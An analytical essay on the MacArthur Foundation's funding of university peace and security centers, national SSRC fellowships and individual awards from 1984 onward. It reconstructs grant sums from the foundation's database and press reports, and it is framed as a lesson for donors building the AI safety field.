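# The MacArthur Foundation's 1980s funding of university peace and security centers, and what it suggests for AI safety

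## Arms control research in 1984 and why MacArthur entered it

The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private grantmaker in Chicago, began a program on international security in 1984, during a tense period of the Cold War. It funded university research centers, a national fellowship scheme, and individual awards open to journalists and activists as well as scholars. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* counts nearly 2,000 grants in the area, worth roughly $550 million, by 2023, the year it planned to end its nuclear work. Donors who now fund AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, also have to decide whether to build up a young field through universities, and the MacArthur program has had four decades to show results.

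Arms control means agreed limits on weapons and their use, while disarmament means abolishing the weapons. A treaty that caps each side's missile launchers but lets both keep thousands of warheads is arms control. People who worked on arms control disagreed about its purpose. Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* (1977) described some who thought weapons were evil in themselves and reluctantly accepted limits as a step toward disarmament, and others who saw arms control as a trial run for a world law of nations.

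Arms control research drew on two overlapping fields, security studies and peace studies. Security studies covers war, military force and threats to states. Peace studies covers the causes of war and the conditions of peace, and its scholars are often more critical of military policy. In 1984, a security scholar might have worked out whether a new missile made a first strike more tempting, while a peace scholar might have asked why the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies. Donors cared about the difference. Officials at the large foundations avoided the words "peace" and "disarmament", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves*, and Arthur Singer of the Sloan Foundation told the paper that Sloan did not consider itself part of the peace movement.

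Field-building is funding meant to increase the people, institutions and knowledge in a subject, rather than to buy one result. American foundations had already done this with area studies, the study of particular world regions. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, Rockefeller and Carnegie money went mainly to university centers, such as those on Russia at Columbia and Harvard, while the Ford Foundation began with individuals, spent $35 million on fellowships over two and a half decades, and added large institutional grants from 1960. A university center here means a research unit with its own director, fellows and budget, usually outside the departments that grant tenure. MacArthur would fund centers and individuals at the same time.

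### Who paid for the field before 1984

The Ford Foundation had largely built the centers that existed when MacArthur entered the field. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, ran Ford from 1966 to 1979. He and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty worried that the arms control experts of the Second World War generation were aging and had no successors. In 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control and security. Harvard got the largest share, about $3 million, and used it to start a center that supported eleven fellows in its first year. Cornell received $400,000 over five years, and Ford also made grants to MIT, Stanford and a graduate institute in Geneva.

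Ford later gave Harvard's program a permanent endowment. The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence* reported the gift in 1977 and quoted an associate dean, who said the program would no longer have to do "job shop" contract studies for the government or rely on "soft" annual grants. His remark suggests that centers without endowments relied on such contracts and grants.

Some of that contract work was about arms control. In 1967, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's International Affairs Center*, the Defense Department was paying one Harvard center to study whether an international agreement could stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was paying it to study Chinese-Soviet relations. The center refused classified contracts and any terms that limited its right to publish, so government money did not always make research secret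 or tame, though an agency had still chosen the question.

It is less clear how far the whole field depended on the Pentagon. Jerome Wiesner, the MacArthur board member who did most to start the program, complained in Physics Today's *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* (1985) that security and arms control programs had never had good funding, "except for those that are captive of the Defense Department." Yet a year earlier Physics Today had written that almost all the money for such research from the 1950s through the 1970s came from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations. The two statements are consistent only if the second is about independent research. On that reading, two private donors sustained a small independent field alongside a much better funded official one. The department certainly had far more money to spend. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism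 in Academia*, an article in an activist magazine, put the department's research and development spending at about $17 billion a year, though little of that can have been related to limiting weapons.

The field was short of people as well as money, at least as the program's staff remember it. Kennette Benedict joined MacArthur in 1987 and directed the program from 1991 to 2005. In a conversation published by the foundation (Benedict, Platz and Schlater, in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*), she recalls that after the Vietnam War many young people stayed out of international security because US policy had disgusted them. Those who remained worked mostly on deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening unbearable retaliation, and she felt the field was "stuck in this singular mindset." This is a funder's recollection, and she gives no numbers.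 The Ford centers had been training fellows for a decade, which suggests that the field lacked people with different ideas more than it lacked people overall.

### The new money of the early 1980s

Other funders were also giving more to arms control. The Reagan administration pursued a weapons buildup after taking office in 1981, and some of its members talked of a "limited" nuclear war. The Christian Science Monitor attributed the surge in private giving that followed to this talk, and a grant officer at one large foundation told the paper that people who understood nuclear weapons found it "very alarming". Foundation staff told Physics Today that by mid-1984, total foundation spending on arms control had roughly tripled since Reagan took office.

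| Foundation | Money for arms control and security | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and Rockefeller together | about $4.5 million a year | January 1981 |
| W. Alton Jones | about $1.2 million | 1983 |
| Ford | $3.7 million in new grants to 16 institutions | April 1984 |
| Carnegie | about $5 million, with $5–7 million likely the year after | 1984 |
| MacArthur | $25 million over three years, about $8.3 million a year | first grants January 1985 |

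So MacArthur's funding was larger than either Ford's or Carnegie's. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report 1983* (1983) listed a budget of about $20 million for all of Carnegie's grants in fiscal 1984, on subjects from early childhood to developing countries.

Physics Today reported that the new program roughly doubled what foundations spent each year on international security, and the program has been associated with that claim since. But if foundations had been spending three times $4.5 million, or $13.5 million a year, MacArthur's additional $8.3 million was a rise of about 60 percent. The Christian Science Monitor counted far more broadly and reported that at least 74 foundations gave $52 million in 1984. MacArthur's yearly sum was about a sixth of that total. Ruth Adams, the program's first director, said instead in The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding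 Lift* that the awards doubled private funds for academic institutions in international and area studies. The doubling probably describes, in rough terms, the growth in money for university research. Nobody disputes that MacArthur had become the largest private donor in the field.

### Wiesner's panel and Ruth Adams

Three members of MacArthur's board spent two years planning the program. Wiesner was president emeritus of MIT and had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science. The other two were Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist at Caltech, and Jonas Salk, who had developed the first successful polio vaccine. All three were scientists, and none had made a career in security studies. MacArthur considered a joint effort with Carnegie, and a panel led by Bundy, who had by then left the Ford Foundation, explored the idea for both. Each foundation ended up with its own program.

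Adams was the planning panel's staff director while she still edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project veterans had founded in 1945. She left the magazine to run the program once the board had set it up. She had no scientific training but had spent three decades among physicists. The Spokesman-Review's *Peace advocate Ruth Salzman Adams dies at 81* records that she was the only woman at the first Pugwash conference in 1957, where scientists from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War met to discuss the nuclear danger. Benedict told Mecklin (2025), in *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, that Adams would start a sentence in a room full of physicists and then light her pipe, making everyone wait for the rest.

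The choice of Adams shaped the program. Like a director from a university security center, she knew the existing scholars, but she also knew the activists and the Soviet scientists. She had helped set up an institute for insect research in Africa because she thought disease and poverty helped make people insecure.

### Nuclear weapons or the causes of war

From the start, the board members, Adams and an advisory panel argued over whether the program should address only nuclear weapons or also the underlying causes of war.

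Carnegie's new program, which its trustees approved in late 1983, was an example of the narrower choice. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, called nuclear holocaust "the overriding problem facing humanity today". He proposed to fund work on preventing and managing US-Soviet crises, public understanding of the risk, and what the behavioral sciences could add to negotiation. He also wanted to look at long-term change in relations between the two countries, so even this program covered more than weapons. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) later summed up the program's purpose as filling gaps in knowledge about the US-Soviet relationship and nuclear policy. Such a design is attractive because a board knows which event it wants to prevent and can ask whether each grant makes that event less likely.

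Wiesner wanted fewer warheads and a lower risk of their use, but as Benedict remembers it, he thought the foundation had to see the weapons in a broader context while tension between the superpowers was rising. Benedict agreed with Adams on this and still does. She argues that because people control the weapons, reducing the risk means reducing the tension between those people. She thinks the field has since missed some of that context by focusing on the weapons alone.

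After a year of debate, MacArthur adopted what its own history calls a flexible approach instead of choosing. It believed that attracting people of different disciplines and backgrounds would lead to more creative solutions. Adams could therefore pay for physicists who studied missile defense and also encourage anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to write about security. This was a reasonable bet for a foundation that suspected the existing experts of thinking too much alike. But a program with so many subjects has no single outcome by which to judge it, which makes the later evidence about its results much harder to interpret.

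### The theory of change

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a funder expects its grants to produce a result. Wiesner described the first two steps of MacArthur's to Physics Today. The program would strengthen the finances of institutions that already did important work, and it would draw in more institutions and individuals from a wider array of disciplines. As a third step, Benedict and colleagues report, Wiesner expected graduate students and postdoctoral fellows to ask "rude questions" that would force established scholars to consider problems they had stopped thinking about. The centers would give these young researchers somewhere to work.

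The first grants, which MacArthur announced on January 24, 1985, followed this plan closely. Harvard, MIT and Stanford received money to spend largely as they saw fit, several other universities received grants to expand their existing work, and the largest single grant paid for national fellowships. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was to study how interdisciplinary work on security could best expand. At the University of California, Herbert York, director of its institute on global conflict, planned to spend most of his grant on doctoral fellowships. UCSD's *The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation has been awarded a grant* (1985) says that one kind of these fellowships was open to students in any discipline whose work bore on avoiding large-scale conflict.

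If the field's problem was that its established scholars thought alike, general support for the most established centers strengthened the people whose minds the foundation wanted to change. The plan could still work if the young fellows were independent enough to challenge the senior scholars at those centers, but those scholars would often choose the fellows and later write their references. National fellowships partly addressed this problem because a body outside the centers awarded them. The individual awards also helped. George Lopez, a peace studies scholar who later held a MacArthur grant, told the MacArthur Foundation that those awards were a smart way to reach beyond "the same academic stars".

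Activist groups got almost nothing in the first round, with one clear exception, the research fund of the Federation of American Scientists. Wiesner said this was partly because there were too many such groups. Undergraduate peace studies programs gained little from the whole boom. Lopez, who then ran one at Earlham College, told The Christian Science Monitor that eight in ten had no outside support. A survey by the Forum Institute in Washington found that almost three-quarters of foundation money in the field went to think-tank work. One former foundation official called this an "elite policymaking mentality".

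The step from research to policy got the least attention. Wiesner's plan had much less on how scholars would influence governments than on how new people would change scholars' thinking. Donors had begun to see the gap by early 1986. Fritz Mosher of Carnegie said that after giving all this money to scholars, the foundations had to ask, "Who's going to pay attention?" Carnegie then made a grant to a magazine, *Nuclear Times*, to put scholarly work into plain language, and MacArthur paid for two new correspondents at National Public Radio. The problem persisted. Looking back on nearly twenty years at the foundation, Benedict told Mecklin she had seen how much of the knowledge it paid for "was locked up in universities", which was partly why she left to run the *Bulletin*.

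## What the grant records show about the university centers

The three best-known university centers received a small part of MacArthur's money. Physics Today reported that Stanford, Harvard and MIT each got $250,000 a year for three years. That comes to $2.25 million, or 9 percent of the $25 million the foundation had announced. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which was to run the national fellowships, got $6.24 million over five years.

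MacArthur's online grant database, which has a page for each grantee, gives a fuller count. Each entry lists the year, the sum and usually the purpose. MacArthur Foundation's *Columbia University* page and its *University of California* page, which covers Berkeley, each list a 1984 security grant of $750,000 that Physics Today did not mention. So at least five universities received the top sum, for a total of $3.75 million. Four more received $300,000 each, according to the pages titled *University of Michigan*, *University of Maryland, College Park*, *University of Chicago* and *Cornell University*. The nine grants total $4.95 million, about a fifth of the announced program and less than the SSRC's single grant.

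The table lists the main grants for fellowships, graduate training and interdisciplinary research at university centers up to 2000. It leaves out grants for single projects and undergraduate teaching, although some were large. In 1997, for example, Stanford and Harvard each received $525,000 for their Preventive Defense Project, and Minnesota received $988,941 for an undergraduate honors program. The years come from the database, which dates the first grants to 1984, although MacArthur announced them in January 1985. A dash means no such grant turned up under the university's various grantee names.

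| University | 1984: work across disciplines and graduate fellowships, over three years | 1987–88: institutional fellowships and related research | 1992–2000: named research and training programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | $750,000 | $1,000,000 (1987) | $2.98 million, consortium with Minnesota and Wisconsin |
| MIT | $750,000 | $1,000,000 (1988) | $764,000, transnational security, with Harvard |
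| Harvard | $750,000 | — | $764,000, transnational security, with MIT |
| Columbia | $750,000 | $1,000,000 (1987) | — |
| Berkeley | $750,000 | $1,000,000 (1987) | $1.05 million, cultural identity, globalization and security |
| Cornell | $300,000 | $800,000 (1987) | $1.12 million, technology and regional security |
| Michigan | $300,000 | $800,000 (1987) | — |
| Maryland | $300,000 | $800,000 (1987) | — |
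| Chicago | $300,000 | $1,000,000 (1988) | — |
| Illinois | amount unknown | $800,000 (1987) | — |
| Minnesota | — | $1,000,000 (1988) | $3.44 million, fellowships, then the consortium |
| Wisconsin | — | $1,000,000 (1988) | $3.29 million, fellowships, then the consortium |
| Indiana | — | $1,000,000 (1988) | — |
| Berkeley and Stanford jointly | — | $1,000,000 (1988), Soviet studies | — |

These grants total about $30.6 million, but the true figure is probably higher because the database seems to omit some early grants. The Harvard Crimson listed Illinois among the 24 American institutions besides Harvard in the first round, but the database page for Illinois's arms control program begins only in 1987.

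### One university under several names

MacArthur has filed grants to the same university under several names, so anyone who looks up a university only once is likely to miss some. MacArthur Foundation's *Stanford University, Center for International Security and Cooperation* lists $750,000 in 1984 and then nothing until 1993. The center also received $1 million in 1987, but that grant is listed on a page titled *Stanford University*, among grants for research on parasites and depression. A third page, for the Walter H. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, lists a 1986 grant of $246,000 for an arms control project on the Asian-Pacific region.

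MIT's four main grants are spread over three pages: the *Office of Sponsored Programs* for 1984, the *Program on International Peace and Security* for 1988, and the *Center for International Studies* for 1994 and 1997. The database has also changed over time. An older version of MIT's record leaves out the 1984 grant, and the ten grants it lists add up exactly to its printed total of $3,557,288. A researcher who relied on that version would have concluded that MIT got nothing in the first round.

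Harvard's grant records are the hardest to interpret. Neither MacArthur Foundation's *Harvard University, Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs*, which covers the university's main security center, nor the page for the Weatherhead Center for International Affairs lists the $750,000 grant of 1984. The evidence for that grant comes from Physics Today and the Crimson. The dash in Harvard's row for 1987–88 may therefore mean only that the grant is listed somewhere else. The Belfer page also has two identical entries of $800,000 for 2009, which could be two grants or one grant entered twice.

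The database's grant durations are not always reliable either. It lists the 1984 grants as "1 year", though their stated purposes give three years, and it lists twelve years for a grant to Minnesota that was meant to last two. The stated purpose is the better guide when the two disagree.

### How Harvard and MIT divided the money

The 1984 grants to the top group were core support, meaning money a center may spend largely as it sees fit. Their stated purpose in the database was to promote "effective and sustained collaboration among researchers from different fields" on international security and to pay for graduate fellowships. Few activities at a security center would fall outside that. Core support moves most of the important decisions from the foundation to people inside the university, though the foundation planned to keep close track of the results, according to Physics Today.

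At MIT those people sat on a new committee headed by Eugene Skolnikoff, director of the Center for International Studies, and Carl Kaysen, director of the Program in Science, Technology and Society. Physics Today also listed two political scientists, a physicist and an electrical engineer as members. This mix suited a grant meant to bring disciplines together, because no single department could keep the money for itself. But all six members were already at MIT. If Wiesner wanted newcomers to ask established scholars rude questions, it was odd to let those scholars choose which newcomers to fund.

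Harvard divided its $750,000 between three programs:

- $300,000 for graduate research, which President Bok's office had not yet decided how to distribute when MacArthur announced the grant
- $300,000 for a new Society of Fellows in international studies
- $150,000 for the journal of the Center for Science and International Affairs, as the Belfer Center was then called

The journal was *International Security*, which the Crimson misnamed *International Affairs*. MacArthur gave another $150,000 for its editorial costs in 1987. Adams told the Crimson that very few of the awards went to publications and that this journal was the most important in the field.

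Only the journal's share, a fifth of the total, clearly went to the center. The Society of Fellows was mainly meant to train area specialists, not to work on arms control. Henry Rosovsky, a former dean, had launched it the previous fall with a start-up gift from another donor, which the Crimson put at $10 million. Masters's *International Center Set To Start in September* describes what seems to be the same program under a new name, the Harvard Academy for International and Area Studies, and puts the gift at $5 million. On either figure, MacArthur's $300,000 was a small addition. Rosovsky said the program was still "really in the planning stage", so the money cannot have supported any fellows at first.

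Part of the grant went to the journal. The center's assistant director, Stephen Flanagan, said the grant would let it keep up the journal's quality without draining the endowment. The center would probably have published the journal anyway, so some of the grant in effect paid for whatever the center did with the endowment income it saved. Grant records can't show what that was. This problem arises whenever a donor gives core support to a center that has other money, and it is worst at the richest centers.

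### Expansion or creation

MacArthur did not create the leading centers. Blinken's *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School* dates the inauguration of Harvard's Ford-funded center to 1973, when Henry Kissinger told the new group "to rebuild the stock of intellectual capital" on international security. McDonough's *$4 Million Granted To Kennedy School* reported Ford's 1977 gift as money for the "creation" of a center, but a comment in The Harvard Crimson on the same gift explained that Harvard would use it mainly to expand an existing program. Ford probably started a program in 1973 and gave it a permanent home and a new name in 1977. Later claims that a foundation "created" a center deserve some suspicion, since even student reporters on the spot could describe an expansion as a creation.

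Columbia's Institute of War and Peace Studies is even older, dating from 1951. MIT's Center for International Studies already had a director who could help allocate MacArthur's grant.

Stanford's founding date is less certain. Several entries in the foundation's own database describe the Center for International Security and Cooperation as "Founded in 1986", two years after the first grant on the same page. If that were right, MacArthur could claim to have helped found it. The 1984 entry doesn't show that the center already existed, because the database files old grants under modern names. But two other sources count against a 1986 founding. Physics Today listed Stanford among the "existing major centers" of interdisciplinary research in 1985, and Stanford had sent the Ford Foundation a third interim report on its arms control work in 1977. The center may have been reorganized or renamed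 in 1986. In any case, people at Stanford were doing this work with foundation money well before MacArthur began funding it.

In some smaller cases, MacArthur did set out to create something. In 1985 it gave Radcliffe College $25,000 to plan a Center on Interdependence and World Peace. In 1994 it gave Stanford $25,000 to establish an independent research center in Tbilisi, Georgia, on resolving ethnic and religious conflict. The database does not show whether either center ever opened, and Radcliffe's page lists no second grant. Minnesota is a better example. *Program receives grant for nearly $1 million* (Anderson, 2000) describes the university's MacArthur Interdisciplinary Program on Global Change, which sat inside an existing center and drew students from five of its colleges. The program's name and funding suggest it would not have existed in that form without the foundation.

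MacArthur mostly enlarged centers that already had directors, scholars and other donors, though it sometimes started programs inside universities. Its 1984 grants to the Stanford and Harvard centers offer little guidance to a donor deciding whether to found a new center, because someone else had already taken the risk of starting those two.

### Why most advocacy groups got nothing

Wiesner's point that there were too many activist groups was practical. To support dozens of them, a foundation would have had to judge each one, while a grant to a university center passed that work to the center. Leaving the groups out also fit the plan, which relied on new scholars and new disciplines rather than public pressure.

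The one clear exception, the research fund of the Federation of American Scientists, received $100,000 a year for three years, as much as Michigan or Cornell. The Arms Control Association, which works to educate the public about arms control, may be another. The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Search* lists $150,000 for it in 1984 to evaluate what was being done for "public understanding" of security and to explore new links between constituencies. The grant paid for a study as much as for a campaign, which may be why Physics Today did not count the association. Even with both groups included, advocacy organizations got $450,000, less than 2 percent of the program.

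MacArthur relaxed the exclusion over time. It gave the Arms Control Association $100,000 in 1987 for public education on arms control, $200,000 in 1990, $200,000 in 1992 and $125,000 in 1994. These grants were small compared with a typical university grant of those years.

### The institutional fellowships of 1987–88

As the first three-year grants were running out, MacArthur replaced core support with institutional fellowships, in which a university or center received fellowship money and chose the fellows. The foundation made thirteen of these grants to twelve universities in 1987 and 1988, totaling $12.2 million. This was nearly twice the SSRC's first grant, which funded fellows chosen in national competition.

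The leading centers' new grants were larger in total but did not increase their yearly support. Stanford's grant rose from $750,000 over three years to $1 million over five, so its yearly support fell from $250,000 to $200,000. The same calculation applies to MIT. The database does not state the term of Columbia's and Berkeley's grants in words, but they probably also covered five years. If the grants to Cornell, Michigan and Maryland did too, their yearly support rose from $100,000 to about $160,000 each. Chicago's doubled to $200,000. In 1984 a top university received two and a half times as much as one in the second group. By 1988, excluding Stanford and Berkeley's joint program, the best-funded university on the list received only a quarter more than the least-funded.

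MacArthur also funded universities that do not appear among the first grants. The foundation's pages *University of Minnesota, Institute of International Studies*, *University of Wisconsin* and *Indiana University, Indiana Center on Global Change and World Peace* each list a $1 million fellowship grant in 1988. Wisconsin's program was on the Third World's relationship to international peace, a subject far from arms control. The joint grant to Berkeley and Stanford, listed on the page for Berkeley's Center for Russian and East European Studies, funded fellowships on a more traditional subject, Soviet international behavior. These grants fit the foundation's aim of drawing in more institutions better than the first round did.

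The sources conflict on the grant amounts. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, January 1988) reported that MacArthur had announced 65 grants worth more than $13 million, and that Columbia, Stanford and Berkeley were among the largest recipients with $600,000 each. The database lists $1 million for each of them. The newspaper may have reported only the first three years of five-year grants, since $600,000 is three-fifths of $1 million, but neither source confirms this. If the database overstates all thirteen grants by the same proportion, their total falls from $12.2 million to about $7.3 million.

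A center could use core support to hire a researcher, run a seminar or shore up a journal, as Harvard did, but it had to spend much of an institutional fellowship grant on people. The fellowship grants also covered "related research and support activities", though the database does not record how much went to those. This requirement protected the money for training from a center's other needs, but it did not address the weak point in the foundation's plan, which was that senior scholars would often choose the fellows.

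MacArthur kept making small project grants alongside the large ones, with much more definite aims. MIT received $88,000 in 1987 for a computer model to analyze cuts in nuclear arsenals. Cornell received $3,500 in 1986 to survey members of the National Academy of Sciences about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. For grants like these, one can at least check whether the grantee produced the model or the survey. Maryland received $400,000 for the Nuclear History Project, a multinational effort to record how the nuclear age had affected policy. This was unusually large for a project grant of the 1980s and more than Maryland's whole first grant.

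### The Minnesota-Stanford-Wisconsin consortium

From 1993 the largest share of this money went to a consortium of the University of Minnesota, the University of Wisconsin and Stanford. In 1992 Minnesota had received $500,000 and Wisconsin $400,000 in two-year grants to continue their fellowships. The next year MacArthur paid a total of $400,000 to start the consortium, which it renewed three times, for three years each time.

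| Year | Stanford | Minnesota | Wisconsin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $130,000 | $147,000 | $123,000 | $400,000 |
| 1994 | $884,495 | $860,311 | $859,187 | $2.60 million |
| 1997 | $958,204 | $944,018 | $930,700 | $2.83 million |
| 2000 | $1,006,000 | $992,000 | $977,000 | $2.98 million |

The payments total $8.8 million. The database lists Minnesota's first two payments on a separate page for its Sponsored Projects Administration, and Wisconsin's on a second *University of Wisconsin* page. Stanford News Service's *MacArthur Foundation renews grant for peace and security studies* (2000) gives the same sums as the database for the last renewal, except that it rounds Stanford's to $1 million.

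The three universities shared the money almost equally, even though Stanford was far better known in the field. In the larger table, they received about 44 percent of all the grant money, and Minnesota received more than twice as much as Columbia. MacArthur had begun by giving its largest university grants to famous centers, but by the mid-1990s its main recipients included two universities with no recorded grant in 1984.

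CISAC's *MacArthur Consortium on International Peace and Cooperation* reports that the consortium spent a significant part of its money on research assistantships and fellowships for graduate students at the three universities. It also ran joint workshops, summer institutes and seminars, holding some of the seminars by teleconference because the campuses were far apart. The 1999 summer institute covered international and non-governmental organizations and their growing role in matters such as human rights violations and refugee policy. David Holloway, who led the Stanford part, said the work had broadened his group's understanding of security as the field moved away from nuclear issues and East-West relations.

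It is hard to judge how well this worked from what the universities published. Stanford's release quotes a sociology student who learned qualitative methods through the consortium and planned to use them in his thesis, which is a real but small effect. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Grant boosts study of human security issues* reports that more than 300 graduate students and 100 faculty were involved, but does not separate those who held fellowships from those who came to a seminar. Both releases also say, in nearly the same words, that the work had "stimulated a redefinition and relocation of peace and security studies". In Stanford's version the speaker is Kennette Benedict, whose program was paying for the work, so her statement for a press release is weak evidence that the field had changed.

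Other grants in the 1990s also came with a theme. MIT and Harvard received $375,000 each in 1994 for a joint program on transnational security, and slightly more in 1997. Cornell's institute for peace and conflict studies worked on technology and security. At Berkeley, the Institute of International Studies received $750,000 in 1994 for a program on cultural identity and multiculturalism as problems of international security. These purposes are much narrower than those of 1984. A center still chose its people, but it had now agreed with the foundation on what they would study.

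After 2000 the themes shifted back toward weapons and technical expertise. In 2002 Stanford and Illinois each received $1.35 million, and Cornell $1.1 million, to strengthen scientific and technical advice on security policy. Larger grants followed, such as $1.9 million for Cornell in 2005 and $2 million for Stanford in 2006. Harvard's money went to Managing the Atom, a project on nuclear energy and weapons that began in 1996 and first appears in the database in 1998, with a grant of $791,000. From 2011 Harvard and Stanford used grants of around $2 million each to train nuclear security specialists.

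The later entries are detailed enough to estimate what a fellow cost. In 2014 Stanford received $2.37 million over four years for four to six fellows a year, or roughly $100,000 to $150,000 per fellow per year, including a senior mentor, media training and some research. In 2021 MacArthur gave the center a $1 million endowment to support one nuclear policy fellow every two years in perpetuity. If the endowment pays out 4 or 5 percent a year, a common rate, each fellow will have $80,000 to $100,000. Spending the $1 million at once would pay for about ten fellows for a year each, at the low end of the 2014 estimate, but would leave nothing for later fellows.

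### From a grant's purpose to its results

Grant records are good evidence of what MacArthur intended, how much it paid and for how long. They are less reliable for measuring funding across a whole field, because somebody has to decide which grants count as security. In *Foundations In Security*, a review of the major funders for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Pasic found in the 1990s that existing methods of tracking grants did not capture newer subjects well, and that foundation officers wanted a more reliable system. Funding for security in the Cold War sense had fallen, but Pasic could not easily tell how far grants on newer subjects had made up for it. Support for Berkeley, for example, looks steady into the mid-1990s if its program on multiculturalism is counted as security research, but falls sharply if it is not.

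The records contain almost nothing about results. Many entries from the 2010s list "outcomes", but for Stanford's 2018 grant of $1.6 million, these are part of the award description and record what the foundation hoped to get, including a "cohort of professionals equipped to lead the future formulation of nuclear policy". The older entries don't list even hoped-for outcomes. None of the entries for the thirteen fellowship grants of 1987 and 1988 gives the number of fellows or their names, so nobody can use the database to count the people the money trained or find out what they did afterward.

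## What the grant records show about fellowships and individual awards

MacArthur also supported people who had not been chosen by a university center. With MacArthur's money, the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) awarded fellowships to doctoral students and scholars through a national competition. The foundation gave research and writing awards directly to individuals, who did not have to be scholars.

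### How the SSRC fellowships worked

The Council, founded in 1923, is an independent organization that sets up committees of scholars from different disciplines and runs fellowship competitions. Its president in the early 1980s, Kenneth Prewitt, suspected that the intellectual base of security and arms control studies was too narrow. Worcester (2001), in *Social Science Research Council, 1923-1998*, gives the figures Prewitt used. Between 1978 and 1983, the Council's Africa committee received 724 fellowship applications, of which seven concerned peace or security. The Japan committee received 340, of which two came close to those subjects. Hardly any regional specialists were asking the Council for money to study security in their regions. These figures may understate their interest, since a scholar with a project on Japanese defense policy could have thought an area studies committee was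 the wrong place to send it.

Worcester records that the Council announced the program in its own newsletter in December 1984. By February 1985 it was also seeking applicants through the newsletter of the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), a Washington lobbying group. According to COSSA (1985), the Council offered doctoral students support for graduate training and dissertation research, and offered scholars who already held a doctorate one year of advanced training followed by one year of research. Applicants could come from the social and behavioral sciences, the physical and biological sciences, or foreign area studies. The consortium's members included the national associations of anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists, so the notice probably reached people who never read security journals. In a 1984 document cited by Worcester, the Council called this the first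 major national competition for research and training fellowships in the field.

The year of training was the most unusual part of the design. By 1994 the Council had made the requirement explicit in a listing that appeared in the same issue of its newsletter as Heginbotham (1994), *Rethinking International Scholarship*. Fellows had to undertake training that added "a new competence" to the skills of their own discipline and permitted a significant departure from their earlier work. An anthropologist might have learned how missile guidance works, for example, or a physicist might have studied Russian history.

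The 1985 rules required postdoctoral fellows to spend half the award learning rather than doing research, which could hurt them at a stage when universities judge people by what they publish. But the rules also turned the foundation's hope that disciplines would mix into a requirement for each fellow. The 1984 center grants had the same purpose, but Harvard could still spend a fifth of its money on a journal.

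The Council's Committee on International Peace and Security oversaw the program from 1985 to 2000. Its first members were a strikingly mixed group:

- McGeorge Bundy, who had run the Ford Foundation, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith
- John Lewis Gaddis and David Holloway, historians of the Cold War
- Robert Jervis and Richard Falk, political scientists
- Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action
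- Condoleezza Rice, a Soviet specialist who later became Secretary of State

Bundy and Sharp would probably have ranked few of the same projects first. A committee like this can go wrong by settling on applicants nobody objects to, but it can also let each member champion someone the others would have passed over, which is closer to what MacArthur wanted. The members were still eminent people in or near the field, and some worked at universities that had MacArthur grants, such as Jervis at Columbia and Rice at Stanford. But unlike at a center, no single institution could fill the places with its own students.

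Some evidence suggests that the committee did choose newcomers. Robert Latham, a member of the Council's staff, surveyed the program's first ten years. Worcester reports that he found awards to many women, non-white scholars and people who were not US citizens, and to people in disciplines whose scholars had rarely studied security, such as anthropology, geography and psychology. Latham was describing his own program, and Worcester repeats no numbers from the survey. Still, a staff member would have had little room to embellish simple facts like a fellow's discipline and citizenship.

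Fellowship holders scattered among many universities lack the colleagues that a center provides. The Council tried to make up for this with annual conferences, newsletters, research workshops and an online database. By 1994 it also made grants for small workshops to test established assumptions about peace and security. Anyone funded directly or indirectly by MacArthur's peace program could propose one, including holders of research and writing awards. A separate scheme offered visits of three to six months to a university or research center outside the visitor's home region. In 1994 it was open to scholars, journalists, lawyers and public servants from sub-Saharan Africa, Central and Eastern Europe, and the former Soviet republics other than Russia.

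### What the fellowships cost

Physics Today reported in 1985 that the plan was for 32 pre- and postdoctoral fellowships and two mid-career fellowships a year for five years. That makes 170 awards, so the $6.24 million comes to about $36,700 per award, including any spending by the Council on administration. COSSA's notice does not mention mid-career awards, so these may have started later or been counted as postdoctoral.

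The cost per fellow depends on what "32 fellowships a year" meant. If the Council planned to choose 34 new people every year and support most of them for two years, each fellow cost about $18,000 a year, which is low for a postdoctoral scholar, even in the 1980s. If it planned to have 34 people on fellowships at any one time, the same money supported about 85 people for two years each, at about $36,700 a year per person. On either reading, the fellowships were cheap by later standards. Prices slightly more than doubled between 1985 and 2014, so the higher figure comes to about $81,000 a year in 2014 money. Stanford's center needed $100,000 to $150,000 a year for each fellow by 2014, though that included a senior mentor and media training.

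MacArthur put more into national fellowships, through its grant to the Council, than into its three best-known centers. The Council got about $1.25 million a year for five years. Stanford, Harvard and MIT together got $2.25 million over three years in the first round, or $750,000 a year. The Council's grant was therefore about 1.7 times as large per year, and nearly three times as large in total.

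MacArthur renewed the fellowships three times. The sums below come from the *Social Science Research Council* page in its grant database, and the yearly rates are those sums divided by the stated grant terms.

| Year of grant | Sum | Term | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $6,240,000 | five years | $1.25 million |
| 1989 | $1,884,000 | 14 months | $1.61 million |
| 1990 | $7,620,441 | five years | $1.52 million |
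| 1995 | $6,481,551 | five years | $1.30 million |

The four grants total $22.2 million. The 1989 grant was probably a bridge between the first five-year grant and the second. Its term is the least certain of the four because the only source for it is the database's duration column, which is unreliable.

The program's grants did not keep up with inflation. The 1990 grant was 22 percent larger than the first, but consumer prices had risen by about a quarter since 1984, so it bought roughly the same amount. The 1995 grant was smaller in cash, and after inflation it was worth over a quarter less than the one before. In the same decade, the foundation's largest university grants went to the consortium of Minnesota, Wisconsin and Stanford, which had its own fellowships to award.

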